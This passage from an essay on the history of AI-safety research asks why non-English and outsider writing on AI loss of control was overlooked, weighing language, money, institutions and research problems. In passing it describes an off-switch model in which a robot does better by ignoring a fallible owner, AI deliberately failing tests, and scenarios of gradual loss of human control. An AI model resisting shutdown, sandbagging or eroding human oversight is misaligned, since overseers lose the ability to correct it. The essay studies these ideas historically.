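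AI safety is not unusually insular. Pradier, Céspedes and Larivière (2025), in *A smack of all neighbouring languages*, analysed about 1.5 billion references in research from 1990 to 2023 and found that 98.89 per cent pointed to documents in English. At that rate, a list of 314 works would include three or four in other languages. Articles in English cite even less work in other languages than this average for all articles, so a long English survey that cites none is fairly normal. The true share of references to English documents is probably a little lower, because one of the databases often mislabels texts in other languages as English.

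Pradier and colleagues add that authors writing in English have no disproportionate preference for English sources. Their measure is the share of references that stay within a language, divided by that language's share of all publications. If half the references in Indonesian articles were to Indonesian work, and a tenth of all publications were Indonesian, the ratio would be 5. But English accounted for 86 to 94 per cent of publications in these years, so its ratio could not go much above 1.2 even if English articles cited only English work. The measure therefore can't show whether these authors ignore work in other languages or have little of it to cite.

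The three lists include many foreigners. Muehlhauser's has Isaac Asimov, born in Russia, John von Neumann, from Budapest, and Hans Moravec, born in Austria. Both he and Burden cite Julius Lukasiewicz, a Polish-born engineer in Canada, who wrote in 1974 that an ultraintelligent machine might make the human race redundant. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite researchers from Taiwan and Russia, Hugo de Garis, and even Alfred Nordmann, the German critic of speculative ethics. All of these people had published in English. Lem, who by 1974 had published *Summa Technologiae* and the first part of *Golem XIV* in Polish, appears in none of the three lists.

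### English at the centre of translation

The Dutch sociologist Johan Heilbron describes two ways for a writer from a small language community to become known abroad. The writer can move to an international centre and work there, as Lukasiewicz did, or stay at home and hope to be translated. The second way is harder because most of the world's translations are from a few languages.

About 60 per cent of book translations published since 2000 were from English, up from 43 per cent in 1979. German and French each account for about 10 per cent. Russian, Spanish, Italian and Swedish each account for 1 to 3 per cent, and every other language, including Polish, Japanese and Chinese, accounts for less than 1 per cent. Heilbron calls English "hypercentral" and languages with very small shares "peripheral".

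In international book translation, the languages that most books are translated from are the least open to translations. UNESCO totals cited by Language on the Move, a website about language and society, show 290,828 translations into German but only 145,737 into English, which has a far larger book market. Wu's *Book Translations From Chinese to English* describes the same imbalance between Chinese and English, in both translations and copyright trade.

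Publishers in smaller countries also look at what sells in the large markets when they choose what to translate, so a book that isn't translated into English is less likely to be translated into other languages. This may have kept the critics from reading each other. Truong's argument that competition defeats restraint is the main objection to Zybertowicz's plan for slowing technology down, but a Polish publisher had little reason to notice a French essay that had attracted no attention in English or German.

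The dates for AI books fit Heilbron's account well. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in English on 3 July 2014, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Jan-Erik Strasser's German translation, *Superintelligenz*, followed later that year.

| Work | First appeared | Translations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | English, 2014 | German 2014, Chinese 2015, Russian 2016, French 2017, Japanese 2017 |
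| Lem, *Summa Technologiae* | Polish, 1964 | English 2013 |
| Lem, *Golem XIV* | Polish, 1973 and 1981 | English 1984 |
| Truong, *Totalement inhumaine* | French, 2001 | No known English edition |
| Zybertowicz and colleagues, *Samobójstwo Oświecenia?* | Polish, 2015 | No known English edition |
| Ganascia, *Le mythe de la Singularité* | French, 2017 | No known English edition |
| Jiang's interview in *Wenhui Bao* | Chinese, 2015 | No known English edition |
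| Zhao's essay on the end of human history | Chinese, 2018 | English introduction by Jeffrey Ding, 2018 |

*Superintelligence* was translated into five other major languages in about three years. Lem's *Summa Technologiae* was available in Russian by 1968 and in German by 1976, but took 49 years to reach English. His fame as a novelist did little to get his essays translated into English, even though *Solaris* had appeared in English in 1970. That edition was translated from the French version, not the Polish original.

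Heilbron explains this by following the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu in separating publishers who need quick sales from those who want the respect of critics and specialists. The first group translates almost entirely from English, while the second chooses from many languages. A popular book about AI by a French professor has to compete in the first market, where English-language publishers already have hundreds of manuscripts to choose from. *Summa Technologiae* was eventually published in English by a university press, which belongs to the second group.

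Short texts could reach readers in another language much faster if someone translated or introduced them. Ding introduced Zhao's essay after only two months. *Scientific American* published an English version of the *Digital-Manifest* in February 2017, little more than a year after the German. In the other direction, Turchin translated Yudkowsky into Russian, and Yudkowsky's institute hosts a Chinese translation of his 2006 essay as well as the Korean one. The lineage had volunteers who wanted to spread its ideas abroad, but Truong and Zybertowicz had nobody comparable translating their work into English.

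Translation dates also understate how far English books travelled, because some readers abroad read them in English. The experts at Japan's communications ministry cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in April 2016, more than a year before the Japanese edition came out. Few people at Bostrom's institute could have read the experts' reports in Japanese.

English-language publishers translate little, but their readers may not have missed much, because someone writing in English had already made the same point or soon would. For example, two years before Metzinger published his scenario of a benevolent machine, Sotala and Yampolskiy noted in passing that some philosophers, such as David Benatar, argue for human extinction, and that a machine reasoning about ethics exactly as people do might come to agree. Metzinger's machine reaches a similar conclusion.

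Truong's mechanism also has an English counterpart. Burden and colleagues describe a 2019 scenario by the American researcher Paul Christiano in which competition pushes companies and states to hand more and more work to AI systems. The systems pursue measurable targets, such as fewer reported crimes, instead of what people really want. People lose most of their control without any single point of no return. Christiano also explained how training could produce such systems, which Truong did not. Bostrom's 2004 essay had already presented the general idea in English, only three years after *Totalement inhumaine*. A translation of Truong's book might have brought the idea more attention, but researchers writing in English reached it without one.

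### What an English search misses

Nobody seems to have measured how much writing about AI risk English-speaking researchers miss, but ecologists have measured the problem in their own field. For *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science* (2016), Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland searched Google Scholar in 16 languages for documents from 2014 containing the words "biodiversity" and "conservation". They found 75,513, of which 35.6 per cent were not in English.

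They then checked samples to see how many of these documents an English speaker could have found. Of 94 documents in Spanish, 46 had neither a title nor an abstract in English, as did 28 of 80 in Japanese. If other languages are similar, a search with English keywords would miss between 12 and 17 per cent of everything written on the subject. In a later study of 15 languages, *Growth of non‐English‐language literature on biodiversity conservation*, an average of 39 per cent of the relevant peer-reviewed articles on Google Scholar had no English title or abstract.

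An English title may not make a paper in another language easier to find. Amano had published six papers in Japanese, all with English titles, and Google Scholar could find only two of them by those titles. Missing such papers can have serious consequences. When Chinese researchers reported that pigs had caught bird flu, the World Health Organization at first missed the reports because they were in Chinese-language journals.

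The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Jaan Tallinn co-founded and which also works on AI, was one of the two Cambridge groups behind the 2016 study. Part of the safety community was therefore in a good position to know about the problem.

The percentages do not carry over directly to AI. Only people in Taiwan are likely to record how many fairy pittas live there, and the latest estimate was available only in Chinese. An argument about off switches doesn't depend on where its author lives, so someone else can work it out again in English. Missing a foreign argument should therefore usually matter less than missing a foreign observation.

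Arguments about losing control of AI are harder to find than ecological research because the critics of AI had no common vocabulary, while ecologists in many countries use a translation of "biodiversity". Even a fluent French speaker who searched for "superintelligence" in French could miss Truong, who wrote about the Successor. Lem called rule by machines electrocracy, and Anders wrote about a Promethean gap. Finding these arguments takes someone who knows the local literature and has read the books.

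Pradier and colleagues found that in French-language journals in the social sciences and humanities, typically only about half of the references are to works in English. French scholars in these fields can debate a subject actively, through well-known publishers and journals, and still go unnoticed in the United States. Ganascia, for example, could be influential in Paris without English-speaking readers.

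### Outsiders who could be read in English

Three cases suggest that language was not the main obstacle to outsiders' influence. Metzinger warned about suffering machines in an English book in 2003, de Garis wrote *The Artilect War* in English, and the European Parliament published both Delvaux's draft and the final resolution in English. Burden and colleagues cited none of the three, though all were available to them.

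Each omission may have another explanation. The history by Burden and colleagues is about dangers to humanity, while Metzinger wrote mostly about dangers to machines, though he found English-speaking readers among effective altruists who prioritized reducing suffering. The Parliament's resolution dealt mainly with liability, which a history of research has little reason to cover. De Garis predicted a war but gave researchers no problems to work on.

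Language doesn't easily explain why none of the three lists includes Hans Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility*. The book appeared in English in 1984, five years after the German original, and philosophers of technology knew it well. Its claim that nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence is close to the centre of what Bostrom later called existential risk. *Golem XIV* also came out in English in 1984 and is also missing from the lists.

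Of the outsiders discussed so far, only de Garis and Nordmann appear in any of the lists, and both wrote the cited works in English. Čapek is the only author in the lists whose work had to be translated. Writing in English seems to have helped more than being translated into it, although this rests on very few cases. People who write for an English-language journal or conference also tend to choose questions that its readers already discuss, and they meet those readers. The lists can't separate the effect of language from that of subject.

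A better test would compare similar work by one author in two languages, and Turchin's writing comes closest to allowing this. He published in Russian and English, covered the subjects that interested the lineage and knew some of its members. The 2015 survey lists him in its acknowledgements but does not cite *Structure of the global catastrophe*, which had been available in English for seven years. In his case, neither language nor lack of contact can fully explain the omission.

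Interest in such work was also low. When Muehlhauser posted his timeline, the computer scientist Wei Dai doubted that it had been worth the time, since most readers of the site had little interest in history for its own sake. Muehlhauser replied that it could show how often people reach the same conclusions independently. He had also thought there was a remote chance of finding a good idea he had not met elsewhere, but reported that he found none. But his list consists almost entirely of works in English, so it is poor evidence of what people writing in Polish or German had thought of.

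### Gaps in the record

Some of the evidence is private because subscribers to the Extropians' mailing list, which started in 1991, agreed to keep the early discussions confidential. Muehlhauser thought the agreement covered everything before 1998, but Dai found that the surviving archive went back to 1996. Outsiders still cannot check whether subscribers discussed Lem or de Garis's 1990 article in the list's first five years, when many of the lineage's ideas were taking shape.

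There seems to be no systematic survey of what was written in Korean, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic or Hindi about loss of control over AI before 2018, so nobody can say how much independent work exists in those languages.

Spanish and Portuguese are probably the most important of these languages. They accounted for 64 per cent of the non-English documents in Amano's search. Pradier and colleagues found that Latin America is the only region with an academic publishing system relatively detached from the English-speaking mainstream. A Brazilian or Colombian philosopher can build a career there without English-speaking readers, so independent thinking about AI could easily have gone unnoticed abroad. Imported ideas did appear in Spanish. For example, the Spanish philosopher Antonio Diéguez discussed Kurzweil's singularity at length in *Transhumanismo* (2017).

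South Korea had planned a robot charter in 2007, and in 2018 a government agency there made controllability one of four principles for an ethics of intelligent technology. Korean officials and scholars had therefore very likely discussed the idea before 2018, but it is unclear whether they took it from Japan, from English sources or from their own debate. International databases are of little help in answering this, because they identify publications in Korean, Chinese and Russian poorly.

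Arabic and French are both important languages of scholarship in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, so a search in English would miss work in both. Indian researchers, by contrast, publish almost entirely in English, and a search in Hindi would probably turn up more journalism and fiction than research. An Indian engineer who worried about losing control of machines without having read Bostrom would most likely have written about it in English. That engineer would still count as outside the lineage even though they wrote in English, because a writer's sources are a more important test than their language.

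## Money, institutions and research problems as explanations

Language can't be the only reason AI safety researchers overlooked outsiders, since they also overlooked some who wrote in English, such as Alexei Turchin. The safety researchers may have had more money, stronger institutions or better research problems. Outsiders may also have faced disbelief in their own countries, preferred to write for politicians, or found that insiders excluded them.

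### Money

If money explains the lineage's influence, the funding should have come before the influence, and other projects with similar budgets should have become about as influential.

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a post that first appeared on an effective altruist blog, estimates what organisations spent explicitly on reducing existential risk from superintelligence. The total was $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes. It rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some programme of this kind, and the forecast for 2017 was $10.5 million. These figures are rough and leave out mainstream computer science on verifying and controlling software, so they would not include a German engineer working in that field.

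The Future of Life Institute in Boston accounts for part of the growth. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research on safe AI. Elon Musk then gave it $10 million. Nearly 300 teams applied for grants, and the institute chose 37 and planned to give them about $7 million, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Its later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, puts the total at $6.5 million.

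Open Philanthropy, an American foundation close to effective altruism, had added $1,186,000 to that programme and soon made larger grants of its own. In 2016 it recommended $5,555,550 for a centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, partly to help establish AI safety as a field, as it explained in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016*. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million for OpenAI, and its director joined OpenAI's board (Open Philanthropy 2017). Yudkowsky's institute received $500,000 in 2016 and a further $3.75 million in 2017, according to the foundation's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*.

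RoboLaw, a European project on the law and ethics of robots, is a useful comparison. A university in Pisa coordinated it, and the EU contributed €1,497,966 over 24 months from March 2012, according to RoboLaw's *Project Description*. Robohub's *Robot jurisprudence* (2014) puts the total budget at €1.9 million (about $2.4 million at the time).

| Recipient | First year | Total | Average per year |
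| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoboLaw | 2012 | $2.4 million over 2 years | $1.2 million |
| Future of Life Institute's 37 projects | 2015 | $6.5 million over up to 3 years | $2.2 million |
| Russell's centre at Berkeley | 2016 | $5.6 million over 5 years | $1.1 million |
| Yudkowsky's institute | 2017 | $3.75 million over 3 years | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million over 3 years | $10 million |

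For two years, RoboLaw received about as much money a year as Open Philanthropy later gave Russell's centre, and roughly two thirds of what the entire AI safety field spent in 2014. Yet it had no visible effect on AI safety research.

RoboLaw was funded to address legal uncertainty. Researchers and manufacturers had complained that they could not judge their legal risks, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, and the project's main product was a set of guidelines for the European Commission. A bigger budget would presumably have produced more legal guidance rather than work on loss of control.

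The dates also count against money as the original cause, because the donors accepted the argument before they funded work on it. Bostrom's book had become a bestseller, and Musk had recommended it, before any of the large grants. The Future of Life Institute reports that Musk gave the $10 million after seeing how many leading AI researchers had signed the open letter. Six months later, Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced that a grant from the programme would make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world on the subject.

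Smaller gifts had come much earlier, though. Bostrom had run a funded institute for nine years by the time his book appeared, and Thiel and Tallinn had helped to keep Yudkowsky's circle going. A lecturer with a full teaching load might never have finished the book. So these early gifts probably helped to create the influence, and larger sums followed and increased it.

It is hard to say how much the programme increased safety research. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) cites the institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees organised or took part in, but the foundation thought its own contribution had made a fairly small difference. It had also become more worried that some applicants described their existing work as safety research and carried on as before. The programme may have done more to make the subject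 respectable. Open Philanthropy understood that an official at the US National Science Foundation had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and it notes that Russell argued for including similar language in one of that agency's calls for research.

### Institutions

An institution can keep an idea going after the people who started it have left. If an institute replaces a fifth of its staff each year, about one in ten of the original staff remain after ten years, but just as many people are doing the work. When Hugo de Garis retired around 2010, nobody seems to have taken up his warning.

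Many of the outsiders wrote alone, as he did. Others sat on bodies with a fixed task. The French data protection authority's debate on algorithms lasted a year, and RoboLaw lasted two. The Pisa researchers followed RoboLaw with a summer school meant to teach people to analyse robots and the law "without being lured into science fiction", as they wrote in Robohub's *Europe regulates robotics* (2017). That was a sensible aim for lawyers, but a school with that aim was unlikely to study superintelligence.

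Meanwhile, the English-speaking safety community was adding permanent organisations. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists new research centres, including Russell's, and a second big conference, held at Asilomar in California in January 2017. Several thousand AI researchers signed the principles produced there.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) is the most detailed study of how this community sustains itself. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began in 2022 by looking at who received money from the Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. They then analysed the community's web forums and career advice, its forecasting, its research papers, and its prize competitions.

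They open with an imaginary student interested in the ethics of computing. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the debates online and takes a job at a company that builds language models, while reading safety papers on the same forums in the evenings. At each stage, other people have already set up the next step. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, a transcript from the Overthink podcast, Ahmed adds that recruits came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics.

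A reader whom Truong convinced in 2001 had no group to join and no job to apply for.

But Ahmed and her colleagues can't show that this is why outsiders had so little effect. They studied a much richer community than the one of 2015 and deliberately excluded parallel communities, so they have no comparison group. The available comparisons are mixed. Karlsruhe's technology assessors have had a permanent institution for decades but little influence on AI safety research, because they study predictions about machines rather than the machines themselves. The Russian universal historians had journals and successors, but the successors continued the work on acceleration and not the work on control. Metzinger, however, reached the lineage through a Swiss foundation that already belonged to it. An institution seems to help only if its members work on the problem or know people who do.

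### Problems a student can work on

A research problem is usable if a student can finish it in a year or two and someone else can check the work. Researchers in the English-speaking safety community had learned to produce such problems by about 2016.

For example, that year Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley modelled the off switch as a game between a robot and its owner. Suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits for an owner who knows which it is, the owner will stop the action only if it is bad, and the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. A robot designed to serve its owner's preferences, but uncertain what they are, therefore has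 a reason not to disable its off switch.

The next student can ask what happens if the owner makes mistakes, and can check the answer without agreeing with Bostrom about superintelligence. If the owner is wrong with probability e, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. This falls to 2 when e is 40 per cent. If e is any higher, the robot does better by ignoring the owner.

Several of the Future of Life Institute's grants went to problems like this. Benja Fallenstein at Yudkowsky's institute wanted to improve toy models of an agent that lets its programmers correct its goals. Owain Evans proposed to work out people's preferences from their choices, even though people procrastinate and plan badly. The Swiss laboratory IDSIA argued that mathematical proofs about self-improving machines rest on unrealistic assumptions, and proposed to test such machines under pressure as they grew. Yudkowsky's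 institute preferred proofs, so the programme supported Europeans who disagreed with the institute, provided they had a method of their own.

Truong offered no method. A student could still have drawn a research problem from his theory, for example by modelling companies that use their off switches and companies that don't, and asking what tax would let the first kind survive, but someone would first have had to notice that the essay could be turned into a model. Jiang Xiaoyuan's remark that machines might fail the Turing test on purpose also suggested a good experiment, but in 2015 no machine was capable enough to test. Researchers ran a similar experiment in 2024, and nothing suggests that they had heard of him.

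Japan's list of controllability tasks suggests that technical questions alone were not enough to attract researchers. The communications ministry's experts published it in June 2016, the same month as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The list included technical questions, such as how to design a reward function or an emergency stop, but it attracted hardly anyone outside the policy world, while *Concrete Problems* became one of the standard works of the field.

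Differences between the two texts help to explain this. *Concrete Problems* describes a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its reward doesn't take vases into account, and it suggests experiments for each problem. The paper came from researchers at places such as Google and OpenAI, who could run those experiments with their colleagues. The ministry's experts wrote headings for further study and left open what would count as a solution. They had also taken some of the headings from Bostrom, so a researcher in California would have found little that was new. The Japanese case therefore shows that listing the right questions is not enough, but we can't tell from it what a fully worked-out Japanese problem would have achieved.

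Usable research problems seem to matter less for attracting people to the field than for giving them something to work on once they have joined. *Superintelligence*, which brought many people in, is mostly philosophy. A technical programme could fail to persuade even a sympathetic reader such as Open Philanthropy, which in 2016 had "strong reservations" about the research of Yudkowsky's institute and found its technical quality hard to judge.

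The field still recruits in this way. *Math for AI safety* (2026) offers mathematicians open problems as "entry points", advises them to start with the simplest interesting case, and lists mentoring programmes, institutes and funders. Some results come with proofs that a computer can check, so readers don't have to rely on a stranger's reputation to judge their solution.

### Sceptical colleagues and other readers

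Many AI researchers in Europe and China thought fears of losing control were premature or foolish. Ganascia called the singularity a myth, and Deng Zhidong reassured Chinese readers that it had not come. In Japan, Preferred Networks reportedly left the ministry's process. A doctoral student in Paris or Shanghai who wanted to study loss of control would have had trouble finding a supervisor.

A student in Boston would also have met professors who were sceptical of AI safety. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that most academics regarded the subject as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies how neural networks work, compares their suspicion to what people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. This hostility did less harm to the English-speaking safety community because donors paid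 its researchers and forums published their work. Academic scepticism therefore matters mainly where nothing else supports the work, so its effect is hard to separate from that of a lack of institutions.

The open letter of January 2015 also gave English-speaking researchers some protection from ridicule. Its signatories included research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind. The German-language paper that Metzinger and the Swiss foundation published that November had the support of eight professors.

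Many outsiders were trying to reach governments and the public rather than laboratories. Jiang spoke to a newspaper, Zybertowicz advised a president, and the French authority wanted a public debate. RoboLaw's members presented their guidelines at a session on legal affairs in the European Parliament on 24 September 2014, and four months later the legal affairs committee set up its working group on robots. RoboLaw's members were seeking influence there, though the timing doesn't prove they had any. Counting citations in AI safety papers is therefore a poor way to judge such work.

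The lineage wrote for researchers, but its ideas later reached politicians too. As Bareis and colleagues point out, the president of the European Commission repeated an American warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a 2023 speech to the European Parliament. The lineage was also lucky in some of its early readers. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former member who is now one of its harshest critics, says in Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had been involved in the movement long before they started the company. None of the outsiders is known to have had a reader who later founded a leading AI laboratory.

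### Did insiders exclude outsiders?

Critics say that AI safety's ties to effective altruism and rationalism made it ideologically uniform and excluded outsiders. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces this criticism to Ahmed, Torres and others. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue containing Ahmed's study, told Hendrix that the movement uses money to funnel scientists and policy people into one ideology.

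Some of the field's habits support the charge. According to *From paperclips to bombs*, moderators on LessWrong, the forum where much of this research first appears, read every newcomer's first post before publishing it. Transformer reports that a stricter forum for alignment research admits only people whom existing members trust, and that working on the subject professionally is not enough. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety keep rediscovering existing methods.

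In reply, insiders can point to the 2015 grants, which covered law and economics as well as computer science and were open to applicants anywhere in the world, according to CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre on existential risk. Open Philanthropy counted eight of the 37 grants as going to people or organisations within effective altruism, so most went to others. Insiders also defend relying on people they know because it saves time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. *Studying People to Study AI* adds that the field has since broadened to include subjects such as technical governance and the safety of whole systems.

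The grants are a better answer than the appeal to speed, because a three-month delay would have mattered little for ideas that dated from 1964 or 2001. Lists of trusted people are also hard to join from a distance, which is why *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes public records that outsiders can check. However, only people who hear about an open call can apply. About 12 per cent of the 2015 applicants succeeded, and comparing that rate between countries would be a fair test of exclusion, but the institute's announcement names only the winners.

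Most of the critics' evidence dates from 2022 or later and concerns people who already worked in English. There is no sign that anyone in the lineage turned away Truong or Zybertowicz, since hardly anyone there knew they existed. For the period before 2018, it is much easier to argue that insiders ignored outsiders than that they excluded them.

### How many cases each explanation fits

The outsiders fall into ten cases: Lem, Truong, de Garis, the Russian universal historians, Turchin, Metzinger, the French, German and Polish critics of delegation, the European Parliament, Japan's communications ministry, and the Chinese scholars. In the table, an explanation fits a case if the obstacle was clearly present. This is a matter of judgement, and an obstacle can be present without having been decisive.

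| Obstacle | Cases it fits | Main exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No usable research problem | 9 | Japan's ministry |
| Written mainly for people other than AI researchers | 8 | Turchin and Japan's ministry, in part |
| No organisation to continue the work on AI | 6 | Universal historians, Metzinger, European critics, Japan's ministry |
| Sceptical AI researchers or companies at home | 2 | Elsewhere the evidence is thin or later than the work |
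| Exclusion by the anglophone lineage | 1 at most | Turchin is the only plausible case |
| Lack of money | 0 | No case has evidence of it |

The top two explanations are hard to tell apart, because people who write for legislators or general readers have little reason to state a problem that a programmer could solve. Japan is the only case with technical questions, and there the lack of an audience and laboratories is the more likely explanation. Lack of money comes last because there is no evidence that a grant would have changed how researchers received any of these ideas, though money does help to explain why the lineage grew so fast after 2015.

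Kulveit, Douglas and their colleagues, whose *Gradual Disempowerment* resembles Truong's theory, faced neither of the top two obstacles. They worked inside the field and wrote for people who could follow up their work. Their case was also easier to make, because by then companies were handing work to AI on a scale that Truong could only imagine.
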